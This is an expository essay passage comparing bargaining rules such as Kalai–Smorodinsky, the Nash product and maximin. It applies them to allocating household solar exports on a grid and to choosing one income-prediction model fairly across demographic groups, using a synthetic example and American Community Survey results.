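Matt and colleagues favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule partly because it does not compare households' utilities, but the Nash product does not compare them either. Scale invariance also protects only against errors in the unit, and still assumes that every kilowatt is worth the same to a given household, which is often false.

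Suppose a kilowatt-hour saves a home 30 cents if used there and earns 10 cents if exported. If the first scheme in the table equalised shares of money instead of kilowatts, A's exports would rise from 4.4 kW to 4.8 kW and B's would fall from 0.6 kW to 0.2 kW. Counting from each home's own use gives the same allocation in either unit, because every further kilowatt earns the same export price. The second scheme's baseline is therefore a good reason to prefer it to the first, but this doesn't affect the choice of rule.

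Their main argument against the Nash product is that it violates individual monotonicity, so a home could lose from an expansion meant to help it, which would discourage homes from upgrading their panels. A home can lose from a change to the grid itself, such as a new cable, but not from adding panels. Suppose A adds panels and the Nash rule is applied again. If A generates no more than its old panels could have produced, the outcome was already available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule had already chosen it, and A's output is unchanged. Otherwise, A generates more than its old panels ever could.

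The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule rewards new panels, but it reduces the neighbours' exports. The grid in the example carries 5 kW of exports whatever A installs, so B loses every kilowatt that A gains. Under the Nash rule applied to exports, the homes export 3 kW and 2 kW, both before and after the upgrade. An operator who wants to encourage investment might accept B's loss, but one who promised equal access to the grid could not easily defend it.

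The remaining advantages are practical. The operator only has to find one number, the largest common share that keeps the voltage within its limits, and can tell every household what its baseline and ideal are. A common share can waste power, though, if one home is on a branch where its exports do not affect the overloaded part of the grid. Leximin would let that home export more.

### One predictor for several groups

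A company that uses one model to predict income or credit risk for several groups of people has to decide whose errors matter most. Han and colleagues treat the groups as bargainers. A group's utility is the negative of its average prediction error, its disagreement point is the error of a simple baseline model, and its ideal is the error of the best model for that group alone. Four ways of choosing a model then correspond to four bargaining rules:

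- Minimising the largest group error is maximin on utility levels.
- Maximising the smallest reduction in error from the baseline is maximin on gains, the same idea as Kalai's egalitarian solution.
- Minimising the largest regret, which is the gap between a group's error and its best possible error, is the equal-loss rule.
- Maximising the smallest share of the achievable reduction is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

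Their synthetic example has two groups and one input. The outcome rises by 2 for each unit of the input in group 1 and by 7 in group 2. The outcomes include random noise, with a variance of 1 in group 1 and 9 in group 2. A single model has to use one slope, θ, for both groups, so its average squared error is (θ − 2)² + 1 in group 1 and (θ − 7)² + 9 in group 2.

The baseline ignores the input, so θ is 0 and the errors are 5 and 58. The best possible errors are 1 and 9, so the achievable reductions are 4 and 49. Han and colleagues report the results for regret and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the other results follow from the same formulas.

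| Rule | Slope | Group 1's share of its achievable reduction | Group 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin on utility levels (largest error) | 5.3 | −172% | 94% |
| Equal loss (largest regret) | 4.5 | −56% | 87% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.11 | 69% | 69% |
| Nash product (proportional fairness) | 2.56 | 92% | 60% |
| Maximin on gains (smallest reduction) | 2 | 100% | 49% |

The two maximin rules are at opposite ends of the table. Group 2's noise keeps its error at 9 or more with any model, so maximin on levels treats group 2 as worse off and raises group 1's error from 5 to 11.9 to reduce group 2's. The noise doesn't affect maximin on gains, because it is also part of the baseline error. Group 1 can never gain more than 4, and its gain is the smaller one at every useful slope, so this rule gives group 1 its best model. The result of maximin therefore depends on the baseline from which utilities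 are measured.

A negative share means that the group would do better with no model. Han and colleagues point out that their rule never causes this if the baseline is one of the available models, because the baseline gives every group a share of zero and the rule can always do at least that well. Maximin on gains and the Nash product offer the same protection, because it comes from measuring gains from the baseline rather than from dividing by the ideal.

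### North Dakota and 400 other comparisons

Han and colleagues also used the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the logarithm of income for full-time workers. In North Dakota, age reduces the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. When age is the only input, minimising the largest regret gives non-white workers 82% of their achievable improvement but makes predictions worse for white workers, who get −74% of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both groups 57%.

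The regret rule's allocation looks lopsided only in percentages. White workers fall short of their best by 174% of their potential and non-white workers by 18% of theirs, but the two shortfalls are about equal in absolute terms because non-white workers' potential is ten times as large.

The regret rule is not maximin, so its failure here does not count against maximin. Han and colleagues report that both maximin rules also end up far from equal shares in North Dakota. White workers have a much smaller gain than non-white workers at the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, so maximin on gains moves the model in white workers' favour, the opposite of what the regret rule does. If each group's error grows with the square of the distance from its best slope, as in the synthetic example, the reported shares imply that white workers would get all of their achievable improvement and non-white workers about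 a quarter of theirs.

Groups in the survey often differ greatly in how much they can improve. The 400 configurations combine 50 states, two ways of grouping workers (by sex or by race) and four inputs used one at a time. For each configuration, Han and colleagues divided one group's achievable improvement by the other's.

| Result across the 400 configurations | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest ratio | 0.04 and 3.48 |
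| Median ratio | 0.80 |
| Nearly equal potentials (ratio from 0.8 to 1.25) | 27% |
| Potentials that differ by more than a factor of two | 26% |

The differences were larger between racial groups than between the sexes. For householder status, which records whether someone is the reference person for their household, the potentials of the racial groups differed by more than a factor of two in 86% of states. For education, the potentials of the sexes differed by that much in 4% of states.

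These ratios measure how far apart the rules could be, not how much harm any of them does. When the potentials are equal, the regret rule, maximin on gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give the same allocation. Models with one input also exaggerate the problem, since most real models use several. Using all four inputs instead of age alone lowered the ratio for race from 2.14 to 1.14 in California and from 3.48 to 1.71 in Hawaii. In North Dakota the ratio was still 0.32 with all four inputs, so the choice of rule would matter there even with a fuller model.

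### Are the errors comparable?

Han and colleagues defend the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule by arguing that a unit of error may not mean the same thing in groups that differ in predictability. In the income example, however, both groups' errors are in the same unit, and an error of a given size may well do a person the same harm in either group. If so, the size of a group's improvement matters as well as its share of the maximum possible.

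If white workers' potential in North Dakota is 1 unit and non-white workers' is 10, moving from the regret rule to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule improves white workers' predictions by 1.3 units and worsens non-white workers' by 2.5. The regret rule leaves white workers worse off than they would be with no model. Whether the move is fair depends on how much weight to give that harm, which a bargaining axiom cannot determine.

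Han and colleagues recommend a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everybody, and advise against using a model that already balances the groups. Such a model may leave no room for both groups to gain, and its error no longer measures how much there is to learn about each group.

They do allow an existing model with fewer inputs as the baseline. Suppose the company in the synthetic example already uses a model with a slope of 1. The achievable reductions are then 1 and 36 instead of 4 and 49, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky slope falls from 3.11 to 2.71. Group 1's error falls from 2.2 to 1.5, and group 2's rises from 24.1 to 27.4. The people and the possible models are the same, so the change comes entirely from the company's existing model.
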